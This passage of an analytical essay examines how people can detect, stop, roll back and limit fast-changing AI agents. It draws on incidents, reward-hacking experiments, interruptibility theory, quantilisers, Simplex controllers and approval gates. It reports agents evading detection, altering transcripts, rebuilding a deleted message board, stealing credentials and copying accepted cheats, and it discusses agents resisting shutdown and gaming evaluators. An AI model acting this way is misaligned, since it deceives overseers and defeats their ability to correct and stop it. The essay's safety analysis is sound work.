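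Part of the delay came from a failure to detect what the agents were doing. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board and none alerted the company. Although a quarter of the agents in DeepMind's simulation had objected, supervisors cannot count on agents to report one another. OpenAI's agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, which makes it harder to establish what happened.

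The more serious delay came after people had seen warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The people who led the response in July had not understood the significance of an earlier sign, seen in May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

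OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, even though laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment.

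The company also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop. The new rule is a clear improvement for an incident that develops over two weeks, but it would be too slow for DeepMind's simulation, which was over in 27 minutes. At the average rate Knight lost money, a 30-minute delay would still have allowed a loss of about $300 million. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

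These incidents support the fifth premise, but they are not a representative sample, because a company has little reason to publish a long report about an agent that its monitors stopped within seconds.

### When restoring an earlier version works

People can often correct a system by returning it to an earlier state, which engineers call a rollback. At the shop, an engineer might replace today's faulty refund agent with yesterday's version in a few minutes, without first understanding the fault. This greatly shortens the time to act, if the earlier version is sound and still works with everything around it.

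Knight's technicians attempted a repair by rolling back the new code, but the fault was in the old code, so restoring it spread the problem.

Frequent updates make it harder to choose which version to restore. If the refund agent updates itself every hour and somebody finds a fault after three days, there are 72 versions to consider. Assuming the fault persisted once it appeared, an engineer can find the update that introduced it in at most seven tests, by testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. But if the fault affects only one decision in 5,000, the engineer has to replay about 15,000 decisions without seeing it to be reasonably confident that a version is clean, so the search could need more than 100,000 replays. A computer could run these tests quickly, but only if the engineer has an automatic way to recognise the fault.

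A rollback can also restore one part of a system while leaving the cause of the problem in another. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, the rebuild erased the agents' message board as a side effect. The agents had not changed, and by 8 July they had set up another board. Their behaviour came partly from training, where some models had received rewards after using unintended methods, so a clean copy of the service could not remove it. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

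Rolling back a system does not undo what it has already done. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agents' download of four private code repositories. Restoring yesterday's version of the refund agent will stop it from paying false claims but will not recover the money. Sometimes people can reverse the effects separately, as the exchanges did when they cancelled trades after the Flash Crash. CME Group wanted the rules for such cancellations fixed in advance, which would at least spare people from arguing about them during a crisis.

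Behaviour that has spread to other agents is harder to reverse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule. In one set of experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When Vaid then added a line to the shared record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

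Catching cheats immediately worked better but did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Those agents could still read the rejected work, which contained a method that passed the test. Removing a faulty example may therefore do more good than keeping a record of its correction.

Clearing agents' memory seems to help stop cheating from carrying over to new problems. Agents that remembered the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. These results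 come from programming tasks with a planted fault, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Supervisors who want to reverse a spreading fault will need to know how their own agents respond.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

A stop button is of little use if a system learns to avoid it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how an agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do this, and how to prevent it.

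"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more important ones from outside. When it rains, a person presses a button to stop the robot and brings it in. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching a box and 6 for sorting one, and rain interrupts half of its trips before it earns anything. An outdoor trip then earns 5 points on average, less than sorting a box, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though nobody meant to teach it that. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button instead.

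Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's choice of action. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. It should learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next:

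Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, α sets the speed of learning, and γ discounts later rewards. Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to fetch the box, worth 10 points. Q-learning uses that 10 even when a person makes the robot turn back, so going outside keeps its higher value. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed. It averages the 10s and zeros to get 5, so the robot stays indoors.

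"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change that makes it learn from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. It also proves that even an idealised agent that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in a broad class of deterministic environments.

For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proof assumes that there are a finite number of situations and that the agent can get from any one to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation. The probability that people interrupt it may approach certainty, but slowly enough for the agent to go on learning. The guarantee applies in the limit of endless learning, so a robot in its first month could still behave badly. The assumptions also exclude irreversible harm, because the agent can always get back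 to where it was. A real agent that had to try everything might do permanent damage on the first attempt.

The theorem applies less well to today's AI agents than to the warehouse robot. Most of these agents combine a language model with other software, and they may already have learned from their training text what a shutdown is. An agent that rewrites its own code could also replace the learning rule the guarantee depends on. The result is still useful because it identifies a specific way training can teach a system to avoid interruption, and shows how to remove it.

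Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only part of the response time. It would make the stop button more likely to work when somebody presses it, but would not help anyone detect a fault or decide what to do. Knight's router did not resist interruption, yet it traded for 45 minutes while people looked for the cause. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but judged that they did not need to.

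## Setting safe operating limits

The sixth premise is that nobody will keep a system within limits that would let people supervise it again. This could happen because companies refuse such limits or because nobody knows how to design them. Engineers were working on the design problem long before AI, and the US rules for nuclear reactors show their approach.

### Three levels of limit in a nuclear plant

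eCFR's *Technical specifications*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires each reactor's licence to include several kinds of limit. A safety limit is a bound on an important quantity, such as pressure, that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart without the regulator's permission.

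The operator must set an automatic protective device to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. The rule also sets limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment performance needed to run the reactor safely. They cover, for example, the instruments that warn of serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant. If the reactor does not meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy agreed in advance.

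The safe region is every state in which the system stays within its safety limits. The automatic setting is a trip point, and the margin is the distance between it and the safety limit. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a safety analysis assumes a coolant pressure of at most 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), which then becomes the plant's limit. If the pressure could rise by 10 psi a second and the protective device took five seconds to work, the trip point could be no higher than 1,275 psi.

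Limiting conditions may be the most useful idea for AI because they can apply to the supervisors' own equipment. The online shop could let its refund agent run only when a clerk is on duty and the payment counter is working. A similar rule would have barred Knight Capital from trading while its $2 million limit was disconnected from the router.

### From response time to a limit

When harm builds up steadily, the damage is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the response time. So if D is the most damage people can tolerate from one fault and T is their response time, the highest permitted rate of harm is D/T.

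Suppose the shop can tolerate a loss of $5,000 and each false claim costs it $40. The shop took five hours to respond to the faulty refund agent, so D/T is $1,000 an hour, or 25 false claims an hour. The agent was paying 100 false claims an hour, four times that limit.

The shop could respond faster. At $4,000 an hour, it has 75 minutes from the start of the fault to the last false payment. The engineer needs 15 of those minutes and the bank needs 45. That leaves 15 minutes for the clerk to notice and the manager to decide, which took them four hours last time.

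A company could narrow an agent's scope by letting it pay claims of up to $10 and sending larger ones to a clerk. If the agent then made a hundred false payments in an hour, the company would lose at most $1,000.

Alternatively, the bank could install software that compares payments with the usual level for that time of day and automatically cuts the agent off when the excess reaches a trip point. The bank would still pay out $3,000 in the following 45 minutes, so the trip point can be no higher than $2,000. In general, the highest safe trip point is D − rt, where D is the limit on total harm, r is the fastest rate of harm, t is how long harm continues after the trip, and rt is the margin.

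A faster system needs a larger margin, and eventually no trip point is low enough. If the agent served 50 shops and the same fault lost $200,000 an hour, the loss would pass $5,000 in 90 seconds and grow by $150,000 in the 45 minutes the bank takes to stop payments. The owner would have to shorten the run-down, perhaps by having the bank hold each payment for an hour so that someone could cancel it. Faults that spread also need a lower trip point. If losses doubled every 15 minutes, an excess of $2,000 at the trip would become $16,000 by the time the bank stopped paying. To keep the loss to $5,000, the trip point would have to be $625.

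Some limits work no matter how slowly people respond. A newer part of the nuclear regulations, also in the eCFR, requires limits on how much radioactive material a reactor system holds that could escape in an accident. The shop's equivalent is an account with only $5,000 in it. If honest claims come to $4,000 an hour, somebody has to refill the account every 75 minutes and can check the latest payments first.

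Designers can also start from the number of supervisors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks a person for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. Its thresholds for asking are set to fit a budget of interventions. This keeps people from being overloaded, but it does not keep the damage below D. A robot that may ask for help 40 times a day and meets 60 dangerous situations that day will handle at least 20 of them alone.

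Jafari and colleagues would limit the electrical power, computing jobs and data bandwidth that AI development uses. An operator would tighten these limits when measured capability grew too quickly. But their theorem rules out only runaway growth, and a system can outpace its supervisors without it. The paper also omits the details of the control design, so a company could not use it to calculate the right power cap for a review team of a given size.

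### Capping how far training can move a system

D/T limits what a system does. Developers can also limit how hard they optimise it, since beyond some point true quality may fall while the score keeps rising. They usually do this by restricting the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. They subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the divergence, and often adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

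*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers some help in choosing that value by giving a way to estimate, from the original model alone, how much reward could be gained at each amount of divergence. A developer could therefore see before training where extra divergence would stop adding much reward. The paper also proves that the result is further from the ideal as the reward's errors grow and the penalty shrinks.

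A KL cap has a serious weakness as a safety limit, because it restricts the overall change in behaviour but does little to limit the change in any one action. A divergence of 0.37 takes the refund agent from refusing half of all requests to refusing 90%. The same divergence could instead take an action from once in a million decisions to once in 26. At 5,000 decisions a day, the agent would go from taking that action about twice a year to taking it about 190 times a day. That might be tolerable if the action is wording an apology oddly, but not if it is deleting a customer's records.

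Training can lead a model to concentrate its divergence on a rare action if that action earns an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original. With a cap on divergence, they think true quality would probably end up about where it started, because training would give up quality to make room for the rare, high-scoring behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed, capping divergence also limits the average score. They point out that a bounded score avoids the catastrophic case. For example, if one decision could never count as more than one closed request, the agent would gain little from a bug that counted it as hundreds.

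*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead corrects the score itself, lowering it for answers the reward model is uncertain about. This should help with unfamiliar answers, though it can't catch errors the reward model makes confidently. Averaging several reward models has a similar weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining reward models well reduces reward hacking, but that the hacking persists when the models share errors.

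### Stopping before quality falls

A developer can also stop training before further steps could make the system worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop. The researchers first trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimising past some point lowered the true reward.

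The stopping rule is like walking north with a compass that may be wrong by up to 30 degrees. A walker who follows the compass exactly stays within 30 degrees of true north, so every step helps. If a wall then forces the walker to turn, any path within 60 degrees of the compass heading is still within 90 degrees of true north, so it cannot lead south. Beyond 60 degrees it might, and the walker should stop.

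During training, the developer tracks how much the proxy reward rises for each unit of change in behaviour. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when that rate falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. This threshold is half the greatest value for an angle of 30 degrees and about 17% of it for 10 degrees.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, because it assumes the worst-case compass error. If the wall has turned a walker 70 degrees from the compass heading, the walker could be only 40 degrees from true north, and in that case it would have been better to continue.

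Setting θ too large only stops training sooner than necessary, but setting it too small removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with expert judgements of the true result, which are expensive. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the system takes each action in each situation, which is manageable in a small grid but would be much harder for a language model.

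*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes HedgeTune, a method for systems that generate several answers and select one by its proxy score. It uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, rather than a worst-case assumption, to find how strong the selection can be before true reward falls. The search is simple when true reward has only one turning point. The developer needs the true scores, however, and would need new ones whenever an update changed the model's answers or the scoring.

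### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a design that limits rare actions directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those human clerks would take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction, q.

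Choosing at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary actions limits harm that the score does not count. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are ruled out. Even if all the uncounted harm comes from that tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary amount. In general, choosing from the best fraction q limits the expected harm to 1/q times the ordinary amount.

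Suppose one in every 1,000 of a clerk's actions does $500 of hidden harm and the rest do none, so the average harm is 50 cents per action. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and gives the average score in standard deviations above an ordinary clerk's score.

| Actions the agent chooses from | Average score | Highest possible average harm per decision |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary actions | 0 | $0.50 |
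| Best 10% | 1.75 | $5 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | $50 |
| Best 0.1% | 3.37 | $500 |

Each row after the second adds less to the score and multiplies the possible harm by ten, so a mild quantiliser gets over half of the benefit with a hundredth of the risk. Picking the best of ten ordinary actions has the same tenfold bound on harm, because ten draws make any given action at most ten times as likely to appear. Its average score is slightly lower, at 1.54.

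A quantiliser that uses the best 10% can have a KL divergence of 2.3 from ordinary behaviour, far more than the 0.37 in the earlier example. Yet it can make a one-in-a-million action at most ten times as likely, or one in 100,000. For preventing rare disasters, limiting how much likelier any single action can become matters more than limiting how much behaviour changes overall.

Under the bound, the safe amount of optimisation also depends on how quickly the shop can respond. The refund agent makes about 1,040 decisions in the five hours the shop takes to respond. With an expected harm of at most $5 per decision, the total is at most $5,200, just over what the shop can tolerate. If the shop could respond in half an hour, it could let the agent choose from the best 1% with the same limit on total expected harm. If the agent served 50 shops and the response still took five hours, the ordinary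 harm of 50 cents per decision would add up to $26,000, which is more than the shop can tolerate even without optimisation.

The bound is useless if nobody knows how much harm ordinary actions do, or if ten times that amount would be a disaster. *When to use quantilization* explains that the bound also fails if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. For instance, one ordinary action in ten might do $1,000 of hidden good and another one in ten $1,000 of hidden harm. The average effect is zero, so the bound on harm, ten times the average, is also zero. But if the score favours the harmful tenth, a quantiliser that picks from the top-scoring 10% will do $1,000 of harm every time. In that case, only plain imitation of the clerks is safe.

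Long tasks are another difficulty. If harm requires three particular actions in a row, and each can become ten times as likely, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the computing required is manageable, but it assumes that the harm from each action is independent of the others. The refund agent roughly fits that assumption, since one false payment does not make the next one worse, but a programming agent may not, because it could assemble a harmful program from ordinary lines of code.

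### A simple controller in reserve

Limits on training cannot correct a running system that is already approaching an unsafe state. Control engineers have a design for this called Simplex. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarises the version that Lui Sha published in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify with a simpler, less capable one that engineers can be confident is safe. The system switches to the simpler controller when the complex one gets too close to danger.

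The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. For example, a cart that must not hit a wall might have a simple controller that can only brake, slowing the cart by 2 metres per second every second. From 4 metres per second, the cart needs 4 metres to stop. If the system checks the cart's position every tenth of a second, the cart can travel another 0.4 metres before the switch, so the trip point is 4.4 metres from the wall. At 8 metres per second, the trip point is 16.8 metres from the wall, almost four times as far.

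The complex controller can be opaque because the safety argument does not depend on it. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switching rule and their model of the cart. This is particularly useful for systems that keep changing. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the design as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and applied it to a process used in making computer chips. Luo and colleagues describe a more recent version that takes over from a learned controller when that controller issues a potentially unsafe command, retrains it, and then gives control back. Its developers studied it on a ground vehicle and an artificial pancreas.

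Simplex is much harder to build for a general AI agent. The cart's safe region is easy to define because position and speed alone determine whether braking will work. Nobody can similarly define every harmful e-mail an agent might send, or every combination of harmless-looking steps that ends in a break-in. It is also hard to tell how close the agent is to the edge of its safe region, or how fast it is approaching.

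The agent may not have a safe fallback either. Stopping is safe enough for the refund agent, whose customers can wait for a clerk. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave them unusable.

Engineers can replace the written description of the safe region with a learned one. In Recovery RL, one model estimates the chance that a robot will break a constraint, and another takes over when that chance gets too high. Researchers tested the method in simulation and on a surgical robot. The drawback is that the switch depends on a learned estimate, which can be wrong in ways the designers did not foresee.

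For many agents, the practical choice is to write down part of the safe region. A "shield" corrects actions that would break a formal rule, such as a ban on entering a certain area. A company could use similar rules to stop an agent from spending above a limit, connecting to outside computers or deleting backups. These rules would have blocked some of the routes to harm in recent incidents. But as Luo and colleagues stress, a safeguard cannot protect against a hazard that its description omits. The technical half of the sixth premise is therefore false for harms that people can count or block, and largely unresolved for the rest.

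### Whether a system can game its limits

A limit is a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The shop's automatic stop triggers when total payments are unusually high, so it would miss a fault that made the agent pay false claims and refuse honest ones worth the same total. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays claims of up to $10 unchecked, they will send thousands of claims for $9.99.

Training can also use up the margin a designer hoped for. If the agent could score higher by crossing a limit, training that rewards the score and forbids only the crossing will tend to push the agent up to the limit. The shop should therefore calculate its margin as if the agent were always just below the trip point, even if the first version seldom came near it.

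Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot might defeat a check on its grip. It could edit the program that does the checking, or move the camera so that a slipping object is out of view. The refund agent cannot edit a limit that the bank enforces, but the bank can still act on false information from the agent.

The objection is less damaging to limits than to targets, because a limit does not have to measure quality. If an account holds $5,000, the agent cannot spend more than that, even though the balance does not show which claims are genuine. Simple quantities controlled by someone other than the agent therefore make good limits, even though they would be bad targets.

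### What limits cost

Some limits greatly reduce a system's usefulness. If only one claim in 20 is for $10 or less, the shop's clerks would have to handle 4,750 of the day's 5,000 requests, and the agent would hardly be worth having. In Simplex, engineers who cannot calculate the recoverable states exactly have to draw the boundary cautiously, so the simple controller takes over more often than necessary.

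How much a limit hinders a system depends heavily on the kind of limit. An automatic stop at $2,000 has almost no effect on a day when it isn't triggered. The D/T limit also gives a company that wants to run faster a reason to supervise better, since halving the response time doubles the permitted rate of harm. Limits can even improve performance. Luo and colleagues cite a robot system called GLIDE in which most practice attempts succeeded with guardrails and few did without them. A bad attempt is worse for a robot than for a chatbot, so the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of AI.

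Good design can reduce the cost of an operating limit but seldom removes it. A formula for setting the trip point can't determine whether a company will accept the remaining cost when its rivals don't, because that depends on incentives.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose that for a year the automatic stop goes off only by mistake. The manager, tired of false alarms, raises the trip point from $2,000 to $4,000. The next fault like the first one will now cost $7,000 instead of $5,000, but until it happens, the lack of trouble will make the old setting seem too strict.

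A year without a serious fault is weak evidence that a system is safe. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that such faults occur on fewer than about one day in 122. It gives no information about how much damage a fault would do, which the trip point is meant to limit.

The nuclear rules guard against this kind of drift in several ways. An applicant for a licence has to submit a summary of the reasons for its limits, so a later manager who wants to relax one can see what it was meant to prevent. The approved limits are attached to the licence, so a plant cannot loosen them on its own. Operators must also test, calibrate and inspect the equipment, and if they find that an automatic safety system does not work properly, they have to act and record the cause even if no accident followed.

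Regular tests would help the shop because its margin can shrink even if no one changes the trip point. Each month, the shop could plant a burst of false claims that the bank will later cancel, and time how long payments continue after the stop. If the bank's run-down has grown from 45 minutes to an hour, the shop has to lower the trip point from $2,000 to $1,000.

### When the system changes and the limit does not

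A limit that suited the old version of a system may not suit the new one. The shop's $10 limit works while the agent pays each claim in a single payment. If an update teaches it to pay in instalments, it can pay a false $400 claim in 40 payments without breaking the rule. The agent may have learned to use instalments because customers liked them, rather than to evade the limit.

Luo and colleagues find the same problem throughout robotics. For example, an update can change the scale on which a robot's software expresses its movements, so a limit written in the old numbers may allow a different physical movement. A new gripper or a revised reset routine can also undermine a safeguard that passed all its tests on the earlier robot. The researchers recommend recording which version of each component a safeguard was tested with, and treating the test as out of date when a component changes. They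 also want the part of the system that makes updates to be unable to relax its own limits. These are mostly design requirements that they infer from past failures, and nobody has yet tested them over several generations of a robot that revises its own learning procedure.

The shop can make its limits last longer by basing them on effects outside the agent. A cap on the total each customer can receive in a day would still work after the change to instalments, and the account balance would still work as a limit after almost any update. But the trip point of $2,000 depends on how fast a faulty agent can lose money, and a new version may lose it faster. The shop would have to remeasure that rate after each update, which it could not do if the agent updated itself every hour.

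## Approving changes before they take effect

The shop could give its staff time to remeasure the refund agent by holding back each update until they finish. This is an approval gate, a test or sign-off that a change must pass before it takes effect. The institutional half of the sixth premise is that nobody will accept the delay. This section first covers what a gate can check and how much gets past it.

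### Changes that come with a proof

The Gödel machine, the theoretical program after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named, has the strictest approval rule on record. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program in which one part works on a task while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the known facts about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine changes itself only after finding both, and the change may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

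The usual utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Leaving the program alone includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite has to beat that option too. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that every accepted change is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems implies that some improvements are unprovable in principle, and many more would take too long to prove. This limitation seems to matter more than Schmidhuber allows. He argues that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists, but the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on fixing real programming bugs without proving anything.

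The greater difficulty for supervisors is that the proof only concerns the utility function as written. Suppose the refund agent were a Gödel machine whose utility was the number of requests closed within a day. A rewrite that refused every request would pass, and its proof would be short and valid. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A proof using that axiom would be equally valid whether those bits recorded a satisfied customer or a bug.

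The formula also sums rewards over the machine's remaining life, which Schmidhuber notes the machine may be able to extend by its own actions. A rewrite that made the agent harder to switch off could therefore pass the approval check, because an agent that keeps running closes more requests.

### Changes that pass a test

A gate based on examples doesn't require anyone to write down the goal. A clerk who reads 300 replayed decisions can object that a refusal was unfair without defining fairness. But a sample with no visible faults can miss rare ones, and it covers only requests like those replayed. Luo and colleagues warn that a self-modifying program may overfit its evaluator, getting better at the test but not at the job. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that defeated its false-claims detector passed this kind of gate with a perfect score.

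Repeated attempts make an approval gate less effective. Suppose a gate catches 80% of bad changes, and an agent responds to each rejection by submitting a slightly different version. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, a bad change has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. An engineer might give up after two, but an agent can produce five versions in a few minutes. The people who run the gate should count attempts and hold back some test cases that haven't been used on earlier versions.

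Errors also build up differently with proofs and tests. If the axioms are true, the five-hundredth proof is as reliable as the first, but if an axiom is false, every change that relied on it is suspect. With tests, each approved change adds a small risk of a fault that the test missed. The shop might sensibly require a proof for the price limit and use tests for everything else. Neither would show whether the shop had asked for the right thing, so someone would still have to compare the results with what customers were owed.

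### How a 1% risk accumulates

Suppose each approved change has a 1% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and the faults are independent. The chance that at least one of n changes contains such a fault is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 changes and 99% for 500. An agent that updates monthly takes more than 41 years to make 500 changes, while one that updates hourly takes about three weeks.

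| Chance of a serious hidden fault per approved change | At least one in 100 changes | At least one in 500 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If faults come in clusters, the chance of having at least one is lower, although the average number stays the same.

A second, independent test that catches half of the faults the first one missed moves the shop from the top row to the next, which is not much help over 500 changes. A stricter gate can help more, but it also rejects more good changes. Suppose five proposals in every 100 are seriously faulty. A gate that rejects four of the five and 10% of the good ones approves about 86 changes, of which roughly 1.2% are faulty. A gate that rejects 98% of the faulty ones and half of the good ones lowers the faulty share to about 0.2%. The shop would then still have a 19% chance of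 at least one hidden fault in its next 100 approved changes.

Testing alone is hardly a practical way to reach the bottom row. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approved change in 10,000 has a serious fault, the shop would need about 30,000 approved changes in a row without one.

Batching means releasing several changes together, which gives staff more time for each check. Bundling alone doesn't reduce the risk, because ten changes with a 1% risk each make one release with a risk of nearly 10%. But if staff use the extra time to test the whole release so well that only a 1% risk remains, 100 changes in ten releases carry a total risk of about 10%, down from 63%. This assumes that people can check ten changes together as reliably as one, which is doubtful, since ten changes can interact in 45 different pairs. When something goes wrong, the engineers also have to find out which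 of the ten changes caused it.

Unlike a gate, retesting the live system removes faults that have already got in. Suppose the shop audits the agent after every 25 changes and each audit finds 80% of the hidden faults then present. With a 1% risk per change, the average number of hidden faults levels off at about 0.3 just before each audit. Without audits, it would reach five after 500 changes. But if every audit misses the same kinds of fault, and these make up 20% of the total, they accumulate to an average of one after 500 changes. Audits also happen after changes take effect, when some of the harm may be irreversible.

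### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Medicine already uses a version of the approval gate that does not require a new decision for every update. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. In its guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three documents.

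The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and what results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including accumulated risk.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided that each new version finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images not used in training. The company could not release a version that finds only 93%. If it wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, however good the test results are.

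Under this arrangement, people make the slow decision before the updates begin. It works because the device has one job and doctors can usually establish afterwards whether a lung had collapsed. The shop could use a similar plan, which might let the refund agent reword its messages and adjust its thresholds within a stated range. The update that taught it to pay in instalments would then have gone to a person, because the plan didn't list it. The arrangement is a much worse fit for an agent whose value lies in finding improvements that nobody thought of. With a short list of permitted changes, the agent could do little, but a broad entry such as "better tools" would allow almost any change.

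The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without outside review.

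It is also not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The sixth premise is therefore false as a general claim about institutions. Medical device manufacturers also have rivals, yet they hold back updates until the updates meet conditions that an outside body has approved. But neither rule covers a laboratory that uses a new model to help design the next one.

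### What the AI companies have promised

Companies mostly set their own rules for that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective.

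Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public reports that at least one outside party reviews. These measures add closer monitoring, but none requires the company to hold back a model until somebody approves it.

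The policy's recommendations for the whole industry come closer to requiring approval in advance. Under them, a developer would have to make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals and that not even its chief executive could bypass its internal controls. Anthropic would like third parties to decide whether such arguments are good enough. But it will not commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

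The threshold may not trigger in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

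Acting on a forecast makes sense if the measurements arrive late, as Anthropic concedes in its filing that they do. But it also makes the decision hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic has kept the forecasts confidential. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that as it uses its own models to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become difficult for people to understand and control. Anthropic thus comes close to acknowledging that the first premise may come true within the company.

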